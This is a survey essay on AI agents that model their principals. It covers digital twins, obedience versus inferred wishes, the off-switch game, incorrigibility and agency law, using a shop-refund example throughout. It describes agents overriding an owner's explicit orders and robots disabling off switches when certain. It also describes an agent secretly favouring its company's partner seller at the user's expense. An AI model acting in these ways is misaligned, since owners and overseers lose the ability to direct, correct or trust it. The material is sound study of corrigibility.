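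Past choices are informative about new choices of the same kind but much less so about anything else, which helps to reconcile the twins' weak results with Ellis and Huang's better ones. An agent can learn a good deal from a log of refunds about how the owner handles refunds, but the log would be a poor guide to how she treats a supplier who delivers late.

Adding more detail or using a different model has not solved the problem so far. In Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Training a model further on people's answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers do, but it recovered less of what was particular to each person. Some of the missing information was in the records, since a regression that had also learned from other people's answers to the same question explained 15.35% of the variance in the deviations, compared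 with 5.28% for the twins. Ahn and colleagues don't present this as a fair comparison, because the twins had no such answers to learn from.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Models given people's writing, or even their measured personality traits, often stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits. Wang and colleagues point out that digital twins' answers could be shuffled at random among people without changing the averages. Correct averages might be enough for a market researcher, but they don't help an agent that acts for one person.

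### How twins distort the people they copy

The errors are also systematic. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to what the same language model answered with no information about the person than to the person's own answers. They were even closer to the answers of a twin built from demographics alone, which suggests that the model relies on stereotypes. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so an agent of this kind would serve some principals worse than others.

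Twins also judged algorithms in hiring more acceptable, and targeted advertising less intrusive, than their human counterparts did. If an agent managed its principal's privacy settings based on such judgments, it might share more than she would and describe the result as her preference.

The digital twins were also too rational. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave several models a set of classic tests of judgment. In one, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model. However, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while the other models reproduced five to seven.

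When a twin leaves out its principal's mistakes, it replaces her answers with ones the language model tends to give. A regression leaves out noise differently, by removing variation around her own average. The twin's answer may be the one she would give on reflection, in which case she might welcome it, but the method doesn't check this. The same tendency towards the model's own answers produced the views on hiring and advertising.

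### Why errors matter more when people are complex

Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks how much such errors matter when clones search for a partner, an employee or a therapist on someone's behalf. She compares two ways to search. In the first, a person meets a few candidates and chooses the best. In the second, the person joins a platform where unlimited numbers of AI clones meet, and gets the candidate whose clone is closest to their own.

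In her model, each person is a point with k coordinates, one for each trait. The searcher sits at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the candidates are spread evenly through it, and a closer candidate is a better match. The chance that a random candidate is more than a distance r away is 1 − rᵏ. Adding this up over all distances from 0 to 1 gives the expected distance to one random candidate:

k/(k + 1)

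The chance that two candidates are both more than r away is (1 − rᵏ)², so meeting two and choosing the closer one reduces the expected distance by

k/((k + 1)(2k + 1))

The second meeting cuts the distance from .50 to .33 with one trait, but only from .993 to .990 with 150, because almost everyone is far away when there are many traits. With k traits, the share of candidates within half the radius is (1/2)ᵏ, which is half with one trait and fewer than one in a thousand with ten.

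A clone is the person's point plus a random error on every trait. The platform's best possible result is a candidate whose clone coincides exactly with the searcher's, which means the errors have cancelled the real distance between the two people. With one trait and a typical error of .05, that distance is probably small, and the searcher would need to meet 17 people to do as well. With many traits, hardly anyone is actually close to the searcher, so two clones that coincide most likely belong to people who are far apart and whose errors happened to cancel that distance.

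As the number of traits, k, grows, the benefit of a second meeting therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, and the benefit of the platform shrinks faster. This leads to Liang's theorem that, with enough traits, meeting two people gives a better expected match than searching any number of clones. In her simulation with 10,000 clones, meeting two people became the better option at about 150 traits. A larger pool doesn't reverse this result, though for any fixed number of traits, sufficiently accurate clones do.

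The result depends on how the model treats error. As traits are added, the error on each trait stays the same size, but the differences between people on each trait shrink because everyone's position must lie within the same ball. The standard deviation of candidates' positions on each trait is .58 with one trait and .08 with 150. If the errors shrank along with the differences, and were small enough to begin with, an unlimited platform could keep its advantage. The theorem also assumes that every trait matters. Liang acknowledges that clones would do better if a few traits decided the match or predicted the other traits, but cites studies of couples which suggest that compatibility can't be reduced to a few traits.

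The theorem is about clones that look for a match, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that decides refunds. The agent judges each refund request separately, and an error in its model of the owner matters only if it moves the score across the threshold. The danger is greater when an agent uses the model to pick one option out of thousands, such as a new supplier. The model has often overrated the option it scores highest, and a longer list gives more chances for this to happen.

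## When an agent that infers wishes does better than one that obeys

An agent that has learned about its principal will sometimes get an order that doesn't fit what it has learned. The principal may have made a mistake, or the agent may have misunderstood her. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used a simple mathematical model of this situation to prove that an agent that acts on inferred wishes can do better than one that follows every order, provided its model of the principal is right.

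### A game of orders and actions

The game has many independent rounds. In each round the person orders one of several actions, and the agent then takes that action or a different one. Every action has numerical features, such as a price or a delivery time, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. The agent tries to get her as much value as possible, but only she knows the weights, and the agent can learn about them only from her orders.

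The person is noisily rational. She orders each action with a probability proportional to

exp(value of the action / β)

With β near 0, she almost always orders the best action, and with a very large β she orders almost at random. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones. If there are two actions and the better one is worth 1.39β more, she orders it 80% of the time.

An obedient agent does whatever she orders. An inferring agent estimates her weights from all her orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that is best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare the two using these quantities:

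- obedience is the probability that the agent does what the person ordered
- autonomy advantage is the expected value of the agent's action minus the expected value of the ordered action

The autonomy advantage is zero whenever the agent obeys, so an agent can only gain by sometimes disobeying.

### What the theorems guarantee

The best possible agent starts with an accurate prior, meaning correct probabilities for the person's weights before she gives any orders. It updates these probabilities after each order and acts on the average of the weights. Milli and colleagues prove that in every round this agent does at least as well, on average, as an obedient one. It could always obey, and it does something else only when another action has a higher expected value given everything it knows, including the order.

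They also prove that this agent obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, her latest order is the best action under any weights that could have produced her orders, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. If she does make mistakes, the agent eventually learns her weights well enough to recognise those mistakes. Its advantage then approaches the maximum, the difference in value between the best actions and her actual orders. By then it follows an order only when that order is the best she could have given.

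Suppose the shop owner wants to pay regulars who have no receipt, and orders what she wants 80% of the time. The requests all look alike, and the agent starts out thinking she is equally likely to want to pay or refuse. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of the ordered action by .8/.2, or 4. The agent therefore follows the majority of her orders so far, and follows the latest order if there is a tie.

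An obedient agent gives the owner what she wants 80% of the time. The inferring agent matches it on the first two orders, then reaches 90% on the third and 98% on the tenth. By the tenth order, it has recovered 18 of the 20 percentage points lost to her mistakes. If she ordered what she wanted only 60% of the time, the agent would reach 73% on the tenth order, recovering 13 of the 40 points lost. An agent can eventually do more for a less reliable person, but it takes longer because her orders are poorer evidence. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

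The guarantee holds on average over all the people the agent might be working for. Suppose the agent knows that ten in eleven shopkeepers want to pay such requests, so it starts with odds of 10 to 1 that its own shopkeeper does. If the shopkeeper's first order is to refuse, the odds fall to 10 to 4 and the agent pays anyway. That is usually right, because most shopkeepers who give this order have given it by mistake. But a shopkeeper who does want to refuse has to give the order twice before the agent obeys.

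An agent can avoid this by using maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignoring the prior. Milli and colleagues prove that, given a technical limit on the size of the weights, such an agent follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. It also doesn't need to know how error-prone the person is. In the shop, it follows the majority of the owner's orders whether it thinks she is right 60% or 80% of the time. An agent with the 10-to-1 prior, by contrast, overrides her first refusal if it thinks she is right 80% of the time but obeys if it thinks she is right 95% of the time.

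### Overriding the tenth order

Suppose the owner has told the agent to pay nine regulars without receipts, and then tells it to refuse the tenth. If each order matches her wishes with probability .8, the probability of these ten orders is .8⁹ × .2 when she wants to pay such requests and .2⁹ × .8 when she wants to refuse them. The first is 4⁸, or 65,536, times the second, so the agent pays the tenth regular too. If she had mistaken this regular for a stranger, paying corrects her error.

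But perhaps she refused because she had seen the customer take the kettle off the shelf a minute earlier. The agent's model has no variable for that, so it treats all ten requests as identical and the odds are still 65,536 to 1. The agent is almost certain but wrong, because its odds compare only two possibilities, that she wants to pay every request of this kind or that she wants to refuse every one. They leave out the true explanation, that she wants to pay most of them but had a reason to refuse this one.

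An agent whose model allowed for such reasons would be much less confident. Let e be the probability that she slips, and r the probability that a request gives her a reason to refuse that the agent can't see. Almost all of the agent's certainty came from assuming that r was zero. The probability that an order to refuse is a slip is proportional to (1 − r)e, and the probability that it is sound is proportional to r(1 − e). If e is 20% and r is 10%, the odds that the order is a slip are 18 to 8, or a little over 2 to 1.

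If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the agent should obey whenever r is greater than e, meaning the owner has hidden reasons more often than she slips. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, the agent can't learn from her orders alone which is more common. It would expect nine orders to pay and one to refuse whether she slipped 10% of the time and never had hidden reasons, or had hidden reasons 10% of the time and never slipped.

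### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated agents that used the wrong set of features. Their standard set-up had ten actions and ten features, and the agents used maximum likelihood. Agents that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and some did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Agents with irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and eventually reached the maximum advantage over obeying every order.

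When the agent's model is missing a feature, sensible orders can look like mistakes, as the owner's refusal did. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an agent too many features rather than too few, since each extra feature gives it another way to make sense of an order. Armstrong, by contrast, advised keeping to about five variables in judgmental bootstrapping, because he wanted stable predictions from a limited number of cases. But a variable that adds little to those predictions may still explain an order that an agent would otherwise override.

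### An initial period of obedience

An agent can also check its model before relying on it. In another simulation, Milli and colleagues had an agent obey its first ten orders. After each one, the agent estimated the weights from that order alone and checked whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. An agent that uses maximum likelihood and has the right features should nearly always pass this check, because it follows a first order whenever some set of weights could justify the ordered action. If the agent failed too often, it concluded that its model was missing something and obeyed all later orders. This agent did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

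The check detects only orders that no set of weights could justify. Suppose a person chooses among ten flights and the agent's model considers only price. Whatever weight it gives price, the best flight is either the cheapest or the most expensive, so an order for a mid-priced flight shows that the model is missing something. A refund request has only two possible answers, and some set of weights will justify either one, so the shop's agent would pass the check every time, however poor its model was.

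Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another way an agent with a broken model can pass a trial period. Suppose the agent's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when left to choose. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the agent predicts every order correctly. Once the trial ends, it performs the bad action every time. In the shop, this could happen if the software recorded cash refunds and store credit under a single code.

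### Why an uncertain agent would wait

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can check its plan with the principal before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have reason to do so. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about U.

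If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the human's decision shows the robot whether U is positive, and this game has no penalty for waiting.

For example, suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund on a large order. Paying is worth 10 to the owner if the claim is genuine and −50 if it is fraudulent. The owner can look at the claim herself, but she may judge it wrongly, with the same probability in either case. The expected values are:

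| Agent's belief that the claim is genuine | Pay at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 10% of the time | Wait, owner wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.7 |

An agent that is 90% sure should wait unless the owner is wrong more than about 36% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should pay at once if she is wrong even 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot completely certain of the human's wishes has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

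They also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of waiting = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, as the action gets better. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. So the robot defers only if it is uncertain and trusts the human to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think deference is always right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

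Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful. In simulations, the robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. An agent also has less incentive to wait as it learns. In Milli and colleagues' game, each order makes the agent more certain of its owner's wishes, and so less likely to gain from asking her.

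Later work on the off-switch game mostly relaxes its assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, describes how small changes to the game can remove the incentive to defer, such as playing it more than once or adding a penalty for human feedback. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework for games in which an agent must infer the goal of the person it is helping, also called assistance games.) In the shop example, waiting for an owner who is never wrong gains 5 when the agent is 90% sure, but only 0.5 when it is 99% sure. If interrupting her reduces the payoff by 1, the agent that is 99% sure won't ask.

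### When the agent's starting assumptions are wrong

Carey objects that the theorems exclude the cases where people most need an off switch, which are those where the agent's model is broken. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the agent values the risky action at 2 or 54.

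The faulty agent always takes the risky action, regardless of what the person orders or how much it learns about her wishes. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain in all the others. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the agent expects no benefit from obeying it.

Hard-coding the agent to shut down on command does help. The person can then order the safe action every time, and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one anyway. That is worth .9 on average. But a faulty agent will take a route on which nobody can give the shutdown command if it can find one. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only makes up for what the agent expects to lose, any small benefit from avoiding the command is enough to make the agent avoid it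 again.

His examples are deliberately simple, and a sign error is an unusually bad fault, but he argues that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The hooks in Claude Code are a modest version of this idea because they run regardless of what the model decides. The review *Human Control* (2023) concluded that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that, across plausible toy examples, gives a system reason to accept correction.

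A mistaken prior can block correction even when the software has no fault. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the person can put a block on top or at the side. Only the side placement helps with the first shape, while either helps with the second. A side placement is therefore twice as likely from someone who wants the first shape, so it doubles the odds of that shape. If the robot started with odds of more than 2 to 1 for the second shape, it still builds the second, and nothing the person can do with her block will stop it, even if she is perfectly rational.

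Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what those moves reveal. A person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot infers from a block placed at the side that the person wants the first. They prove that in a certain kind of game, one such move reveals the goal whatever the robot believed at first. Other researchers worry that people who aren't trying to signal anything could mislead this robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is at least more responsive to people than a robot that reads their moves literally.

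### How wrong the model of a person can be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) later studied how an error in an agent's model of human behaviour affects its estimate of what a person wants. They prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that even a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred wishes. Its proof relies on an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the agent observes.

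The optimistic result sets a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the inferred wishes ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, and c is a positive constant. The limit means a better model of people guarantees a better estimate of their wishes. The limit depends on a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as a preference grows stronger. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they come to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

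They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The agent had to infer where the pad was by watching the player. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an agent that assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged the pad's position. As the researchers made the agent's model of the players more realistic, its estimates steadily improved.

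Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less hopeful. They object that Hong and colleagues assume the data have a single best explanation, which is rarely true, and they leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Without these assumptions, they prove that the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee a good estimate if the agent is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future or about the effects of actions. In the worst case, the inferred wishes are almost unrelated to the real ones. But Skalse and Abate agree with Milli and colleagues that misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does little harm.

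The two papers are compatible, since Hong and colleagues describe typical errors under favourable conditions and Skalse and Abate describe the worst case. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the agent had only one number to infer, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow the person to want almost anything, and note that narrowing the possibilities might avoid some of their results. An agent that only has to learn how the owner balances money against goodwill is closer to the situation in Hong and colleagues' experiments, provided it is correct to assume that she cares about nothing else.

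An agent that mistakes one kind of human error for another can do more harm than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* reports that wrongly assuming a person was noisily rational (rational apart from random errors) did far more damage than changing the type of irrationality did when the agent knew the type. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An agent that assumes they can see both concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

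An agent can also be wrong about what a person was able to choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this wrongly concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot can infer the opposite of what someone wants. If the shop's card machine was broken on the day the owner refused three refunds, an agent reading the log would wrongly conclude that she prefers to refuse them.

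### Tests with people and language models

An agent that infers wishes can still be useful when its model of the person is imperfect. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that works out what a person is trying to build in a construction game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People who had its help needed significantly fewer actions than people building alone. An assistant that obeyed instructions might have helped them too, so the study doesn't show that inference is better than obedience.

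Language-model agents face the same conflict when a user's stored profile contradicts a new request. Ji, Sun and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Following*, tested GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on rewriting tasks in which following the profile would break an explicit requirement. The models met the requirement in 524 of 576 responses. In 21 they broke it in the way the profile favoured. DeepSeek produced 19 of those, for example by turning quotations into indirect speech when the request was to quote exactly. Without a profile, the models met the requirement in all 21 cases, which suggests but doesn't prove that the profile caused the failures.

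The profile had more influence when it conflicted with a suggestion than when it conflicted with a requirement. When asked to write a reply about a refund, all three models began with an acknowledgement, following the preference in the profile, and put the outcome second. When Ji and colleagues added irrelevant personal details to the profile, GPT put the outcome first, while the other two models still put it second. In a comparison of such cases, following the profile lowered response quality by .28 to .46 points on a five-point scale.

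In this test an explicit requirement was always right, so overriding it could only do harm. *BASIS* (2026) instead tests requests that rest on a false belief. In one case, a user asks an agent to install a software package that is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one in use. An obedient agent reinstalls it and the error remains, while an agent that works out the misunderstanding switches to the right environment. An agent may correctly identify the false belief when asked about it and still carry out the request as given.

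Memory systems can also repeat the mistake of the tenth order, or make the opposite one. According to *HabitusMem* (2026), systems that keep every entry can't distinguish a one-time instruction from a standing preference. If such a system stores the owner's refusal of the man with the kettle, an agent might apply it to the next regular.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for language models. A model should push back on an instruction that would lead to a bad result, but a model that pushes back is harder to stop. The dilemma is less severe if the model asks first, or objects and then obeys. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that treats helping a user as an assistance game and asks questions when the answers are worth having. Its designers test it on simulated users who differ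 from its model of them, so it lacks the perfect model that Milli and colleagues' first theorem requires.

An agent will ask what its principal wants only if it recognises that it doesn't know. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine what to do from cases where they leave it open. An agent built on such a model may take an action that the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

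## Authority: whether a correct prediction permits an act

A regular customer wants to return a blender without a receipt, and the shop's owner tells her AI agent to refuse. The agent's model predicts a 95% chance that by the next morning the owner will regret refusing. Suppose the model has a good record and is right this time. An agent like the ones in Milli and colleagues' game would give the refund, because in that game an order is only evidence of what a person wants. But the owner may also have authority over the agent, meaning she is entitled to have her instruction followed because she gave it.

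The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor has theoretical authority about a diagnosis, while a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 mph has practical authority. Drivers have a reason to keep to 55 because the legislature set that limit, and they would have the same kind of reason if it had chosen 50. A fitted model, however accurate, has at most theoretical authority about the owner. Philosophers disagree about why anyone's instructions should have practical authority, and two of their answers lead to different decisions about the blender.

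### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authority has to help the people under it. A directive normally binds people if they would act better, given the reasons they already have, by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, give the example of a driver who treats the speed limit as settled and, over the years, will probably do better than one who tries to work out the fastest safe speed on every road. Raz calls the limit a pre-emptive reason because it replaces the driver's own calculation.

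Raz had people in mind, and often governments. To apply his account to an AI agent, one has to assume that the agent's reasons come from its job, which is to serve the owner. The argument then goes:

1. The agent should do what the owner would stand by.
2. Her orders bind the agent if it achieves this more often by following them than by following its model.
3. A good enough model achieves it more often than her orders do.
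4. So a good enough model releases the agent from her orders.

The principal could lose her authority on some occasions and keep it on others. Suppose her orders match what she would stand by 95% of the time on Tuesdays and 60% of the time on Friday evenings. The model correctly predicts what she would stand by 85% of the time on both, and its errors are unrelated to hers. When the order and the model disagree about whether to pay, exactly one of them is right. The order is right in 77% of these disagreements on Tuesdays, but in only 21% on Friday evenings. The agent should therefore obey her on Tuesdays, overrule her on Friday evenings, and pay for the blender.

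Critics of Raz doubt that it can be rational to follow a directive without looking at the facts of the case. Raz replies that people should make exceptions only in clear cases, which saves them from deliberating every time. An agent can't use its own confidence, such as a 95% prediction, to identify clear cases if that confidence comes from a faulty model. The agent that overrode the owner's tenth order was wrong even though it was almost certain.

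Raz also wrote that authority must be knowable to the people under it, although Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds other parts of his work that suggest it need not be. Under this requirement, the shop owner's orders would have no authority over an agent that couldn't reliably tell whether they were better than its predictions. The agent often can't tell, because it has only her log.

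The service account may also put the wrong party in charge. On that account, if the owner would run her shop better by following the model, the model should have authority over her, and she would have a duty to do what it recommends. The philosopher Stephen Darwall illustrates this problem with a financial adviser. A client may do better by following the adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand it, and the client isn't accountable to the adviser for ignoring them. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism.

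An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the same conclusion as the adviser example. George opposes the Nazis, but he agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will do it worse than anyone else they could hire. Following their orders serves his own aims best, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him.

Raz can answer the case of the adviser with his independence condition, on which some decisions are best left to the person concerned, even if someone else would decide better. Government psychologists might be able to choose better friends for Alf than he does, but he should still choose his own. This condition would stop the model from having authority over the owner. But it gives her authority over the agent only if the agent, too, has a reason to let her decide. That reason doesn't depend on how well she decides, so it belongs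 to a different account of authority.

### Authority over one's own affairs

On this other account, which can go by the name of the ownership account, the order binds because the matter is the owner's to decide:

1. The shop's money belongs to the owner, and the agent may use it only as she permits.
2. A right to decide includes a right to decide badly, since otherwise it would last only as long as others agreed with the decision.
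3. The owner has decided against this refund.
4. So the agent may not pay it, even if she will regret her decision.

None of these premises depends on how accurate the model is, so a better model does not weaken the conclusion. The most similar view in political philosophy is consent theory. Its defenders, following John Locke, hold that people are by nature equally free, so nobody has to obey another person without consenting to it.

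Opponents of consent theory object that it gives too much weight to perverse choices, since even a perfectly just state would have no authority over someone who withheld consent out of spite. They argue that some ends, such as public order, are urgent enough to justify authority without consent. That may be right, but the blender case involves no end that urgent. It would be different if the blender were dangerous and the owner had ordered the agent to hide this from buyers.

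The owner's authority is also limited in scope. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. A prediction that the owner will regret her decision is more like the objection about efficiency. She would have no authority to order the agent to refuse customers because of their ethnicity, even if the agent were sure she would never regret it.

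It is harder to say which of the owner's decisions should count. She was tired when she gave the order, and saying the matter is hers to decide doesn't explain why her view on Friday should prevail over her view on Saturday. One reply is that she gave an order only on Friday. She could have told the agent, on a calm Tuesday, to hold every Friday refusal until the next morning, and it would then be following her instructions by waiting. But if it waits on its own initiative because she would be glad it did, it is relying on hypothetical consent.

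The two accounts often recommend the same thing. The owner can usually undo a refusal by paying on Saturday, whereas she may not get her money back from a customer who has left with it. If the agent refuses the refund and tells her it expects her to regret the refusal, little is lost according to the service account, and nothing according to the ownership account. The accounts still conflict if the refund can't easily wait, for example because the customer is moving abroad in the morning.

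Even then, the ownership account seems more plausible. A human assistant who paid after the owner had said no would have made a decision that belonged to the owner. The owner might be pleased the next day, but that wouldn't show that the assistant had been entitled to make it.

### What agency law requires

American agency law is closer to the ownership account. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from the standard summary of that law, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal shows that she wants someone to act for her and under her control, and that person agrees. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, "in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that she wants it to act that way. Manifestations are what the principal says or does to show her wishes. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a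 teaching text, tells students to check whether the belief is reasonable and whether it rests on the principal's manifestations.

A prediction of regret doesn't meet this standard because it concerns what the owner will wish tomorrow. The legal test is what she wishes when the agent acts, and she has just told it to refuse the refund. The Restatement also requires agents to follow their principal's lawful instructions, even unwise ones. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that the principal can keep giving instructions and can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. Agents must also pass on information they gain in their work. So a human assistant who foresaw the regret should tell the owner, then refuse the refund if she stands by her order.

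A fitted model is more useful for working out what an order means. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, an agent's interpretation is reasonable if it reflects a meaning that the agent knows the principal gives her words. An agent without that knowledge has to interpret them as a reasonable person would. Suppose the owner writes "give her the usual". A stranger couldn't act on this, but an agent that has seen 40 similar messages may know that the owner means store credit. If "refuse" in the owner's messages has always meant "offer store credit instead", the agent obeys her by offering credit for the blender. In both cases the model is evidence of what the owner is telling the agent to do, rather than evidence that she would be glad if it did something else.

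A model of its principal can also help an agent decide how to carry out an order. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, though others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose that courier, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions. The answer might change if the assistant knew that this employer always took the cheapest service that would arrive in time.

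Implied authority can reach quite far. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers had ordered and opened packages of shingles for homeowners. The court decided that the terms printed on the packages bound the homeowners.

But a model can't extend authority beyond what the principal has expressed. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives a version of the courier example in which the employer sets a $100 limit. If spending $150 exceeds the assistant's authority, the assistant has to pay the extra $50. This would be true even if the assistant had correctly predicted that the employer would raise the limit if asked, unless the employer approved the expense afterwards.

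Agents can't create authority through their own acts either. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, covers cases where someone only appears to be another person's agent. Such an appearance "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent", and an agent's prediction about its principal is the agent's own work. The owner might still have to honour a refund she had forbidden if she had put the agent in charge of returns and the customer had reasonably relied on its promise, for example by buying another blender.

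The owner's log is a borderline case because she gave it to the agent herself. If she said "decide these the way I have", the log is part of her instructions, and fitting a model to it is a sensible way to follow them. If she shared it only so the agent could look up old purchases, it doesn't authorize the agent to pay anyone. If she later watches the agent pay regulars without receipts for months and never objects, the agent may reasonably conclude that she approves. Neither the log nor her silence would authorize the agent to pay a customer after she had told it to refuse.

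Desai and Riedl doubt that courts should apply agency law to software directly. The law assumes that agents consent to the relationship and controls them through penalties such as lost pay and damages. Software can't consent and doesn't fear penalties. Treating it as a legal agent might also help companies escape liability. Air Canada argued that its customer-service chatbot, which had promised a fare the airline didn't want to offer, was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held the airline liable.

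Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of goals for engineers to meet by other means. For example, a spending limit in a payment system may restrain software more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person. But such a limit applies equally to a $40 refund the owner wanted and one she forbade, so it enforces only the instructions she can turn into fixed checks.

### When the platform owns the model

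Agents also owe their principal loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit, but the company that runs an AI agent may have other interests. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with the first seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

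Desai and Riedl add that the motive need not be money. An agent might pay $350 for a record player that another shop sells for $300, because its training favours sellers committed to ending animal cruelty. They also discuss the rules OpenAI published in February 2025, which ranked the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's. They argue that if a company gives an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, the agent is legally the company's agent and not the user's.

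A fitted model could make disloyalty harder to detect. If the user has asked for the cheapest offer, anyone who sees both prices can tell whether the agent obeyed. But if the company's model predicts that the user would prefer the seller at $450, the company can claim to be serving the user's tastes, and outsiders can't easily check that claim. The model may also favour the company without anyone intending it. Suppose the company has always listed its partners' products first, and users have bought more of them as a result. In a model fitted to those purchases, the effect of the listing will appear as a preference.

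Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents for loyalty and disclosure as well as the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They think a requirement to avoid conflicts of interest in shopping may be clear enough for companies to show they have met it. They want limits on that loyalty, because the rules that let a company overrule its users also stop users from doing harm, such as by spreading defamatory material.

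### Responsibility and correction

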